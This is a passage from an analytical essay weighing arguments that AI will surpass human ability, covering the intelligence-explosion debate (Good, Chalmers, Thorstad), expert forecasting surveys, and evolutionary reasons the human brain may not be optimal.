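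That reply is weaker against the last possibility, because a limit set by the designers would lie near the human level for a reason. If people cannot tell good work from better work once both exceed their own, they will not know which changes to a machine are improvements. As with testing narrow programs, this matters little in chess, where game results show which program is better, and much more in running a company, where results take years. So even if the extension premise holds in general, machines could pass people quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check and much more slowly at the rest.

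### Whether anything better is possible

*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (AI Impacts, 2022) argues that people will very probably create superhuman AI at some point. It defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and substantially exceed it on some.

The first step in the argument is that human brains prove human-level intelligence is physically possible. No single brain proves this if "human-level" means doing every job as well as the best person at it, because nobody can do that. A brain may have room for only one career's worth of knowledge, in which case a machine that could do any career would have to store far more than a brain does and might cost more than one person. AI Impacts therefore points to the human population as a whole, and counts the cost of a task as the wage of the person who does it. By that measure, a system already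 exists that can do any task as well as the most proficient human at the price of human labour. But that system is billions of people, so its existence does not show that one mind could do the same.

AI Impacts knows of no reason to think that brains are near the limits of possible intelligence. It accepts that people already get most of the available value from some tasks, such as choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking or writing down a phone number, though a machine could still do these faster or more cheaply. Many other tasks, such as playing go, seem to leave plenty of room for improvement, though AI Impacts has not seen a careful count of such tasks.

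Machines also have advantages that brains lack, so more capable systems are very probably possible, though that alone doesn't show that people can build them. For example, the water that went over Niagara Falls in the last ten minutes was in a possible arrangement, but nobody could reproduce it on purpose, because nobody could describe it exactly or control the water finely enough. AI Impacts sees no such obstacle to building a superhuman machine. It adds that current AI already does many human-like tasks to some standard, and that it would be surprising if doing them at a human standard took impossibly different methods.

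The remaining steps concern the motive to build superhuman AI, which would be worth at least as much as the global labour market. Its creators could probably keep a substantial part of that value, but AI Impacts regards this as relatively uncertain because legal or social penalties could outweigh the profits.

This is a persuasive argument that human ability is not the upper limit. However, it gives no date, and its definition requires AI to be much better than people only at some tasks, so it doesn't support the claim that AI would pass human level soon or that it would do so on every task.

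### What the machine advantages buy

The figures that AI Impacts gives for machine advantages come from Joseph Carlsmith's summary of Bostrom.

| | Brain | Machine | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second of one component | At most hundreds | About 2 billion | Faster thought |
| Speed of signals | Hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second, with optical links | Larger systems with parts that stay in step |
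| Size | Limited by the skull and the body's energy supply | Up to a warehouse | More memory and more computation |
| Endurance | Tires within hours, declines over decades | Neither | Long stretches of even work |
| Copying | Each expert must learn the job anew | A copy has every skill of the original | A large trained workforce at once |

Computer components are ten million times faster than neurons, but this does not make a machine's thought ten million times faster, because a processor does very little in each tick while billions of neurons work at the same time. A machine may need a great many ticks to match what a brain does in a hundredth of a second. Signal speed matters mainly when the system is large. At 100 metres a second, a nerve signal would take a second to cross a brain the size of a 100-metre building, so the brain would be very slow to coordinate. Light would cross it in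 a third of a millionth of a second.

Copying may be the advantage with the most immediate effect. Training a system usually takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer with enough to train a human-level machine could probably run many copies of it. The copies could also share what they learned. Doctors can learn from each other's experience only by talking, writing and reading, but if a developer trained a machine on the experience of all its copies, every new copy would start with what they had all learned.

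Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a machine that works as well as a human researcher but ten times as fast. Together they do 10,000 person-years of work a year. If the copies also work day and night, while a person works about 2,000 hours a year, the total is more than 40,000 person-years. A project made up of 10,000 separate one-year jobs would take the company a year at most.

Now suppose the project consists of thirty one-year steps, each depending on the result of the one before. A single copy would finish it in three years, and the other 999 could not shorten that. If ten of the thirty years are spent waiting for crops to grow or patients to recover, the machine shortens only the other twenty, to two years. The project then takes twelve years, so the company is only two and a half times as fast as one human researcher.

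Speed and numbers also do not replace insight. Identical copies tend to make identical mistakes, so a thousand of them voting on a move would play little better than one. Partly for this reason, Bostrom distinguishes a mind that is merely faster than a human one, or a large group of minds, from a mind of higher quality. Chalmers does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence, so a human-level machine running a thousand times faster would still be AI, not AI+. He grants that the line can blur, because he thinks a being that did in one second what took hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project five years would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

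Engineers can change a machine, test it, and restore the old version if the new one is worse, which teachers and doctors can't do with students and patients. But although engineers can change any weight in a neural network exactly, they have little idea which ones to change, so direct editing is hard. In practice, they mostly improve networks by changing the design or the training and then training again, which takes time and computing power.

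### Better designers of machines

Editing and retraining become more powerful if machines do them. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Since people had designed it, it could design a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

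Chalmers turns this into an argument for his third premise. If each machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. The argument therefore depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on this thesis.

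At one of Chalmers's talks, a teacher offered a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, but nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, because their brain capacity limits what they can learn. Machine design may differ in both respects, but the parody shows that Good's argument depends on facts about machine design as well as logic.

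Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at everything, but his argument requires only that it surpass them at designing machines. Chalmers uses this to answer people who deny that intelligence is a single quantity. He needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and some link between it and the other abilities people care about. The link can be weak. If programming ability grows 10% a generation and has to grow a thousandfold before some other ability grows a hundredfold, the other ability takes 73 generations to do so, instead of the 49 it would take if it grew as fast as programming.

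In this form, the argument no longer implies that machines would be superior on every task. Chalmers finds an explosion in scientific ability more plausible than one in the ability to be happy, and he calls it an open question how strongly abilities are linked. He adds that a machine that is superb at design might not need an ability itself if it could build other machines that have it. Machines could then do more tasks, but the designer would still need a way to recognise success at each one.

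### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most detailed criticism of an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that their intelligence would then grow by orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate.

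Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put vastly more people and money into it, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not change this, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves.

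Research does get harder, but copying AI systems could greatly increase the effort put into it. A ten-thousandfold increase in research effort would more than offset three successive eighteenfold falls in productivity, since 18 × 18 × 18 is 5,832. The increase would only postpone the slowdown, though perhaps for a long time.

Adding researchers does not remove a bottleneck. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the other tenth at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Improving AI takes energy, raw materials, equipment and factories as well as ideas, and Thorstad does not believe that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Bottlenecks also weaken a related argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 1996 and later abandoned. He argued that if computing speed doubles after every two years of research,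 and machines running on those computers do the research, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This works only if building the new chips speeds up as much as designing them.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it seems absurd to say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance.

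This argument partly depends on the choice of scale. In chess and go, performance is measured by Elo rating, and each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten. When a rating rises linearly, that ratio therefore grows exponentially. Chalmers had already noted that for any measure of intelligence that explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, such as its logarithm, that does not.

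Even steady linear progress would carry a machine past the best humans, because human ability stays roughly constant. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously obstruct research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His arguments count heavily against Chalmers's third premise, which concerns machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, but much less against the second, because the distance from an average person to just beyond the best one may be small.

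Thorstad's argument about the third premise is stronger than Chalmers's. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis was that Alan Turing, whose design ability was only somewhat greater than the average person's, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Chalmers also confuses design ability with intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, and his ability to do so is a reason to think his design ability was far above average.

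Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Bostrom, who models the growth of machine intelligence as design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that improvement becomes easier as machines become more intelligent, and cites past progress in computing as support. But that progress took more and more effort, which suggests improvement was becoming harder.

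A machine could also become much more capable without getting much more done. A researcher who has ideas ten times as fast still needs a laboratory, money and permission to use them. Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but he expects available energy to last for many generations of AI+ and these machines to find more. Such constraints limit how fast greater ability would change the world, but they do not keep people ahead of machines at any task.

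### How much better prediction could get

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala uses research on human experts to examine whether some tasks are so unpredictable that extra intelligence is of little use. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as little data as possible, which actions will best achieve one's goals. He accepts that unpredictability limits what intelligence can do, because small measurement errors grow over time, so predicting further ahead can take exponentially more data and computation, as in weather forecasting. But he sees no reason why people should already be close to those limits.

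People with long experience perform well in some fields, such as weather forecasting, chess, accounting and test piloting. In others, such as clinical psychology, parole decisions, stockbroking and intelligence analysis, they often do little better than novices. Feedback largely explains the difference. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right, while an intelligence analyst faces a new situation each time and may never learn whether an assessment was correct.

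Where feedback is quick and plentiful, a machine can learn from far more of it than human experts can. Where feedback is poor, the experts have little skill for a machine to overtake, but the machine may also have trouble learning to do better. Some of these fields may contain no patterns, while others may contain patterns that people haven't found. Weather forecasting was once mostly guesswork, but meteorologists became real experts after they developed better theories. Sotala thinks the behaviour of individuals could become more predictable in the same way, noting that software can already infer someone's personality from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends can.

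Forecasting tournaments give some idea of how much room there is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project asked volunteers for the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch, and scored them from 0 (perfect) to 2, with 0.5 for random guessing. A forecaster who always gave an 80% chance to what then happened would score 0.08. After the first year, the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, had a score of 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away, although some of them spent only a few hours a day on it. Much better prediction does not, then, always take exponentially more effort. (A popular claim that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secret data rests on an anonymous remark to a newspaper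 columnist.)

Machines might improve on human working memory, the information a mind can actively use at once. People seem able to mentally simulate only about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can have tens of thousands of variables. A machine could also investigate many parts of a question in parallel and combine the results. But Sotala warns that adding memory chips to a computer simulating a brain would not expand the simulated person's working memory, since its limits may come from how the brain is organised. Expanding it would partly depend on better algorithms.

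Learning speed varies widely between people, which suggests that there is room for improvement. Sotala cites a long-running American study of exceptionally talented young people. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter later earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. In a group selected at a rate of one in 10,000, the figure was 19%. The benefits of greater ability therefore do not seem to run out near the top of the human range, although these figures cannot show what happens beyond it.

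One objection is that knowledge comes from dealing with the world, which takes time however fast the learner thinks. Sotala answers that much of the necessary feedback is already recorded. Chess players learn more from predicting the moves in published grandmaster games than from playing, and the internet holds an enormous record of people talking, arguing and persuading each other. This works less well for some tasks, because recordings of people responding to each other don't show how they would respond to a machine trying something new.

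Sotala reaches the moderate conclusion that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, and that nobody can rule out its gaining major real-world abilities in a fairly short time. Like AI Impacts, he argues well that intelligence can exceed the human level, but his case for how soon machines would do so is weaker.

### What AI researchers expect

In several surveys, AI researchers have estimated when machines would reach human level. The median respondent in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gave an even chance that machines would do most professions as well as a typical human by 2040–2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. A late 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used the higher bar of "every or almost every" task that people can do. Its combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060.

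The surveys that Katja Grace and her colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023 are the most useful for judging speed, because her team also asked what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Even chance: all tasks | Even chance: all occupations | Vastly better within 2 years | Vastly better within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 10% | 50% |
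| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 10% | 60% |

The last two columns give the median probability that AI would become vastly better than people across the board within the stated time after first surpassing them at every task, which is roughly the step from AI+ to AI++. The typical researcher thought this unlikely within two years but, in the two later surveys, more likely than not within thirty. That fits Chalmers's "within decades" but not the much faster explosions that some writers expect. Opinions varied widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016 the middle half of the answers to the two-year question ranged from 1% to 25%.

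Answers about the explosion also depended on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked whether it was broadly correct that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "even chance". But in the same surveys, the median probability given to a dramatic acceleration within two years of machines surpassing people at every task was 20%. The different time limits may explain part of the gap.

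The surveys do not directly measure the step from AI to AI+, which matters most for the inference from general intelligence to superiority, because they start from a machine that already beats people at everything. A researcher who expects machines to match people overall in 2030 and surpass them at the last task in 2047 would give the same answer as one who expects both in 2047.

In every survey, the dates for all occupations were more than sixty years later than those for all tasks. The preceding questions may partly explain the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They did not do this before the question about tasks. If this made the difference, people who have just thought of particular hard cases expect full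 superiority much later than people who consider "every task" in the abstract.

The way the question was asked also affected the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of surpassing people at every task put it 17 years away. Those who gave the probability for particular years implied 34 years. Forecasts also varied by region. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia put the date 30 years away, while those who had been undergraduates in North America put it 74 years away. The combined forecast for all tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years over the next year, when ChatGPT appeared. Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting.

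The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say, by 2030, that AI has most closely followed a scenario of "rapid" progress. The institute first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after criticism. An expert could be almost certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to disagree.

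## Why evolution did not make the brain optimal

One reason to expect machines to surpass people is that natural selection, which produced the human brain, has known weaknesses as a way of finding good designs. *Human-level is not the limit*, an introduction by the education project AISafety.info, gives the usual argument that evolution has no foresight and humans are just the first generally intelligent system that worked, so we should not expect the human design to be close to the most effective one. It concludes that an advanced machine, with the other advantages of computers added, would "hugely outperform us" in science, strategy, persuasion and other important domains.

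A design can fall short of the best possible and still be very hard to beat. Biologists have strong evidence that evolution often misses the best design, but the evidence that engineers can easily do better than the brain is more mixed.

### Search without foresight

Offspring differ slightly from their parents because of random mutations. A mutation that helps its carriers leave more surviving offspring tends to become more common, and a harmful one tends to disappear. Selection depends only on a mutation's present effects, so if a mutation would become useful only after three more, its future usefulness doesn't help it persist until then.

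In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright compared this process to movement across a landscape. Each point represents a possible set of genes, and its height represents fitness, the number of surviving offspring an organism with those genes can expect. Selection moves a population uphill until it reaches a local peak, where any single mutation would lower fitness. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* explains that the population can get stuck there, even if a much higher peak lies across a valley. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* cites mathematical results suggesting that complex landscapes have many local peaks, so a population is likely to end up on one that is not the highest.

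Selection can also produce mutation rates that are too low for the best long-term adaptation. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* reports that this usually happens on fitness landscapes with many peaks. Programmers who let simulated evolution adjust its own mutation rate have had the same trouble on complex problems.

### Crossing a valley

A small example shows how much difference a slight loss makes. Suppose that mutation A lowers fitness by 1% on its own, mutation B does the same, and the two together raise it by 5%. If the population has to acquire them one at a time, A must first spread to everyone by luck. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, gives the probability that a single new mutation eventually does this:

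U = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

Here *N* is the number of breeding individuals and *s* is the mutation's advantage, which is negative if the mutation is harmful. For a mutation with no effect, the formula reduces to 1/(2*N*). Each individual carries two copies of the gene, so the new mutation is one of 2*N* copies, each equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones.

| Breeding individuals | Mutation with no effect | Mutation that costs 1% |
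|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 200 | 1 in about 2,650 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | about 9 × 10^(−20) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 4 × 10^(−176) |

A will therefore never spread to everyone in a population of 10,000. It occasionally could in a population of 100, because luck matters more in small groups, but so could many other harmful mutations that don't lead to any improvement.

A does not have to spread to everyone, however. B may arise in one of A's few carriers before they die out, a process that biologists call stochastic tunnelling. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, worked out how often this happens in organisms that reproduce without sex. Most new copies of A disappear within a few generations. About one in 100 grows into a family of roughly 100 carriers that lasts for roughly 100 generations, which gives B about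 10,000 opportunities to appear. Suppose that B arises once in ten million births, and that an individual with both mutations has a 5% chance of founding a line that survives and takes over. The probability that a given copy of A leads to success is then roughly

1/100 × 10,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/20 = 1/2,000,000

That is small, but far larger than 10^(−176). The wait depends on the population's size. If A is as rare a mutation as B, a population of 10,000 produces a new copy of A only once in 1,000 generations, and the wait is about two billion generations. A billion bacteria produce 100 new copies every generation, so the wait is only about 20,000 generations, or a little over two years at one generation an hour.

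Sex can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how far apart A and B are in the genome. If they are far apart, the children of someone who carries both often inherit only one, so the beneficial combination keeps breaking up. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that in such cases the wait grows exponentially with the size of the population. With the numbers above, their approximate formula puts the natural logarithm of the wait at 20 for a population of 10,000 and at 200, or around 10^87 generations, for a population of 100,000. If A and B are close together on a chromosome, children usually inherit both or neither, and a little reshuffling can speed up the crossing by combining an A from one parent with a B from the other.

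So evolution can cross fitness valleys, and bacteria may do it often. Human ancestors were much less able to. They reproduced sexually, a generation took about 25 years, and geneticists commonly estimate that for much of the past million years the population behaved genetically like one of about 10,000 breeding individuals. Nobody knows how much this held back the brain, because nobody has counted the possible improvements that lie across valleys. Weissman and colleagues point out that very little is known about which fitness landscapes are typical in nature.

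### Peaks too hard to reach

In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, Kaznatcheev (2019) used the mathematics of computation to argue that a population sometimes cannot reach even the nearest local peak quickly, although biologists traditionally assumed it would. With 100 genes that each come in two versions, there are about 10^30 combinations. Even on a landscape with only one peak, a path that always goes uphill can pass through so many of these combinations that a population would never reach the top. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares such a landscape to a mountain that has turned into a maze. Kaznatcheev also argues that on some landscapes with valleys, no evolutionary process can find a local peak quickly.

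That stronger conclusion depends on an unproven conjecture about computation that most researchers believe, as Kaznatcheev and Volgering note in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026). Kaznatcheev also leaves open how common hard landscapes are in nature.

If the brain evolved on a hard landscape, it may not even be at a local peak, meaning that some single mutations could still improve it. The mathematical result covers every search method, so engineers searching the same landscape would face the same difficulty. They gain an advantage only if they can search an easier one. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (2026) suggests that a landscape's difficulty depends partly on the size of the smallest set of genes that includes at least one gene from every interaction. Engineers often keep such numbers low on purpose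 by building machines from parts that affect each other in only a few places.

### What history leaves behind

The best-known description of how evolution differs from engineering is *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), by the biologist François Jacob. Jacob observes that an engineer works to a plan, with materials and tools made for the job, and produces things about as good as the technology of the time allows. Natural selection has none of these advantages. It is like a tinkerer who makes something workable out of string, bits of wood and old cardboard. Jacob quotes Darwin, who was not surprised that a bee dies from using its sting, and wondered why biologists had not found more such imperfections.

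In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins lists the causes of imperfection, including time lags, a lack of suitable mutations, the materials an adaptation requires, and evolutionary history. To illustrate the role of history, he imagines engineers who have to turn a propeller engine into a jet engine by changing one part at a time, with each change improving the engine. They would probably never get to a good jet engine.

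The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a standard example of such history. It carries signals from the brain to the voice box, but on the left side it first runs down into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart and comes back up the neck. In fish, the corresponding nerve runs directly to the gills, passing behind an artery. As necks grew longer and the heart moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve with it. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. Each small increase in length did little harm, while moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required a large change in how the embryo develops. A direct route can work well: in somewhat under 1% of people, an artery on the right side develops abnormally and the right-hand nerve goes straight to the voice box, usually without any effect on the voice.

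The retina is a less clear case because its layout has both drawbacks and benefits. In humans and all other vertebrates, the light-detecting cells lie at the back, behind the nerve cells and blood vessels that serve them. Light has to pass through these layers, and the optic nerve leaves through a hole that creates a blind spot. Octopus eyes, which evolved separately, have the detectors in front and no blind spot. But the vertebrate layout places the detectors against a layer of cells that recycles their pigment and removes their waste, with a rich blood supply just behind it. Kristian Franze and colleagues found in 2007 that long cells running through the retina act as optical fibres, carrying light to the detectors with little loss. At the centre of the human retina, where vision is sharpest, the covering layers are pushed aside. Tom Baden and Dan-Eric Nilsson argued in 2022 that the arrangement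 also saves space in small eyes.

No vertebrate could now turn its retina around gradually, so the example shows that evolution can be locked into a layout, but not that the layout is bad. Selection refined the details over hundreds of millions of years until the eye worked very well, and it may have done the same with whatever awkward arrangements the brain inherited.

### Why people did not evolve to be cleverer

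Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turn these ideas into a test for judging which drugs and genetic changes are likely to enhance people. They ask why people have not already evolved the proposed improvement. If nobody can give a plausible answer, the supposed improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer: the tradeoffs have changed since the existing trait evolved, people want something that selection did not favour, or evolution could not produce the improvement.

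Energy is the clearest example of a tradeoff that differs between brains and machines. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. An adult brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or about 410 kilocalories a day. A forager whose brain used twice as much energy would have had to find that many extra kilocalories every day, even in seasons when food was scarce. A machine can get the same energy from half a kilowatt-hour of electricity, which costs about ten cents.

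Birth imposed another tradeoff. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and walking upright limits how wide the canal can be. More growth after birth would have got round this, but a longer childhood was much more dangerous for foragers than it is now. Caesarean sections have loosened the constraint for people, and machines never had it. How much extra intelligence a larger skull would have bought is less certain. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, and Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, an update of the same work, give 0.4. Differences in size would then account for only 11% to 16% of the variation in ability among people. (That says little about a brain ten times as large, which no person has.)

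The demands on the brain have changed too. Writing is about 5,500 years old, or 220 generations, and for most of that time few people could read. Some hunter-gatherer societies appear to have needed numbers only up to five or ten. Bostrom and Sandberg cite calculations that a gene with a reproductive advantage of 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, and that one with an advantage of 10% takes 92. The time is inversely proportional to the advantage, so a gene for better reading could have reached half the population by now only if its advantage had been more than 4% in every generation since writing began. Bostrom and colleagues think that fairly small changes to the brain might therefore greatly improve people's mathematics and reading. They acknowledge that selection for learning in general would also have helped with both. Reading also mostly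 uses parts of the brain that already served speech, so people are better equipped for it than its recent origin suggests.

Another reason is that selection does not always favour what people value. It favours traits that leave the most descendants, and a talent for proving theorems may never have done that. A forager absorbed in a long chain of reasoning might have failed to notice a leopard. The builders of a machine, however, can choose what to reward, including proving theorems.

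Evolution also could not produce some things at all. Genes can only specify proteins, which work in water and exert weak chemical forces. Some bacteria make microscopic metal crystals, but no organism can join them into a continuous piece of metal, so none could have evolved copper wiring. Bostrom and Sandberg consider it unlikely that evolution could have produced fast silicon chips either, however useful they would have been. Nerves instead send signals by letting charged atoms across a membrane, which is why they are so much slower than the wires and optical links already described. Faster nerve fibres also take up more room. Doubling the speed of a fibre without an insulating sheath requires making it about four times as thick, which gives it about 16 times the cross-section. Insulation greatly reduces the extra thickness needed, but the fibres still compete for space inside the skull.

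Evolution may also have failed to produce some beneficial traits that were possible, because the intermediate steps would have reduced fitness. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest the appendix as a human example of such a "fitness valley". Before surgery, people would probably have been better off without an appendix, because appendicitis was often fatal. But a smaller appendix becomes inflamed more easily, so shrinking it gradually would have increased the risk.

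Bostrom and Sandberg warn against relying too much on this last kind of answer, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers cannot do with the best technology. Their other answers do not require engineers to have great skill. They point out that a mediocre technician who could never design a car could still convert a new BMW into a crude device for collecting rainwater. Someone who adjusts a human brain is in a similar position, because evolution has already supplied the brain. A person building a mind from nothing, however, has to match what evolution achieved before improving on it, so Bostrom and Sandberg's reasons for optimism about enhancing people do not fully apply to machines. Training on human writing narrows the gap, because it gives a machine some of what people have already worked out. The 2021 update adds that as technology advances, it becomes more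 reasonable to expect engineers to outdo evolution.

### Where the nervous system is close to its limits

Parts of the nervous system are hard to improve on. In *Energy, Quanta, and Vision* (1942), Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne reported that people sitting in the dark could see flashes of between 54 and 148 photons. Only about 5 to 14 of those photons acted on the retina, spread over some 500 cells, so any one cell was very unlikely to have received two. A cell must therefore be able to respond to a single photon. In 2016 Jonathan Tinsley, Alipasha Vaziri and colleagues sent single photons into people's eyes and asked them in which of two intervals each had arrived. When participants felt most confident, they were right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

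The eye's rod cells can respond to a single photon, which is the physical limit for any detector. But the eye as a whole falls short of what is physically possible, because about nine-tenths of the photons in a faint flash never trigger a cell. The best artificial detectors catch more than 90% of photons, although they must be cooled to within a few degrees of absolute zero.

The layout of nerve fibres is also efficient. In 1994 Christopher Cherniak examined a tiny worm whose nervous system has 11 main clusters of cells. These clusters could be arranged along the body in 39,916,800 different orders, and Cherniak found that the real order needed the least wiring. But Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag reported in 2006 that moving individual nerve cells in the worm, or regions in the brain of a macaque monkey, could make the total wiring substantially shorter. They attributed the extra length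 to long connections that let signals cross the network in fewer steps, so the extra wiring may well be worth having.

Whether the brain is unusually economical with energy depends on how much computing it does, which nobody knows. In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, but considered figures from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 simple operations a second on 700 watts, which is 35 times the power of a brain. The brain is therefore 3,500 times as efficient as the chip if matching it takes 10^17 operations a second, but less efficient than the chip if matching it takes only 10^13.

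The brain learns from relatively little data. A child learns to speak fluently after hearing fewer than 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions.

Jacob Cannell made the most detailed case for the brain's efficiency in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and a fast, reliable computer needs much more than that. Cannell added the energy needed to move bits along wires, which is a large part of the energy used by both brains and chips. On these assumptions, the brain comes close to the best that any conventional computer could do with the same power. Cannell claimed that once hardware matches the brain's efficiency, it will not improve another millionfold, but did not conclude that machines would stay behind people.

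Several critics replied that the figure for wires describes ordinary thin wires and is not a law of physics, since coaxial cables and optical links can carry a bit a long way with much less energy. Others pointed out that computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go below the limit Cannell used, though nobody has built a practical one. The estimate also depends on how much useful computing each signal between brain cells represents, and uncertainty about this is also why Carlsmith's range is wide.

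Even if Cannell is right about how little energy the brain needs for each elementary operation, the brain could still use those operations poorly. Two programs can run on the same chip with the same electricity, and one can play chess far better. A person who spends an hour multiplying two ten-digit numbers uses far more operations than the task requires, however little energy each one takes.

### From "not optimal" to "easily beaten"

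A design can be far from the best and still be hard to beat. Suppose that 100 yes-or-no choices define a mind, which gives about 10^30 possible designs. If evolution had found one in the top billionth, there would still be about 10^21 better designs, but an engineer who tried designs at random would need about a billion attempts to find one of them. Evidence that evolution missed the best design therefore shows that human ability can be exceeded, but gives little indication of how much work that would take. The amount of work depends on whether engineers can search more effectively than evolution did, or avoid restrictions that evolution could not.

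Machines can avoid some of the brain's limits. A machine that needed 1,000 times as much energy as a brain for the same thinking would be a terrible design for an animal, but a 100-megawatt data centre could run enough of them to do the thinking of 5,000 people. The inference from "not optimal" to "easily beaten" is strongest for limits that come from the body rather than from the difficulty of thinking, such as those on energy, memory, speed and working hours. However, doing more of the same thinking does not always improve its quality.

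Another argument is that better thinking might require little new genetic information. Bostrom and Sandberg cite an estimate that selection can add only a few bits of information to the genome in each generation. The ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, or about 240,000 generations. At three bits a generation, selection could have added about 90 kilobytes since then, less than a photograph from a phone. Biologists dispute the limit, and sexual reproduction may raise it. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a small amount of new information was enough to separate chimpanzees from people who can do physics, and a little more might improve thinking a great deal further. The reply is that those 90 kilobytes modified a brain that evolution had already been refining for hundreds of millions of years, so the estimate does not show that a good mind is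 easy to build from scratch.

Evolution had far longer to refine some abilities than others. Animals have been seeing and moving for more than 500 million years, and primates have been judging each other's intentions for tens of millions. Algebra is a few thousand years old at most. If selection had the most time to improve the oldest abilities, those should be the hardest for engineers to match. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in *Mind Children* (1988). He found it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Face recognition is one exception. It is an ancient skill, but software trained on millions of photographs now does it more accurately than most people.

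The argument from evolution supports the claim that human ability is not the upper limit, especially in mathematics, programming and other skills that are recent in evolutionary terms. But it counts against the claim that machines will pass people on every task at about the same time. On some older tasks, such as detecting a very faint light, people may be so close to the limit that machines could do only slightly better.

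### Training is a local search too

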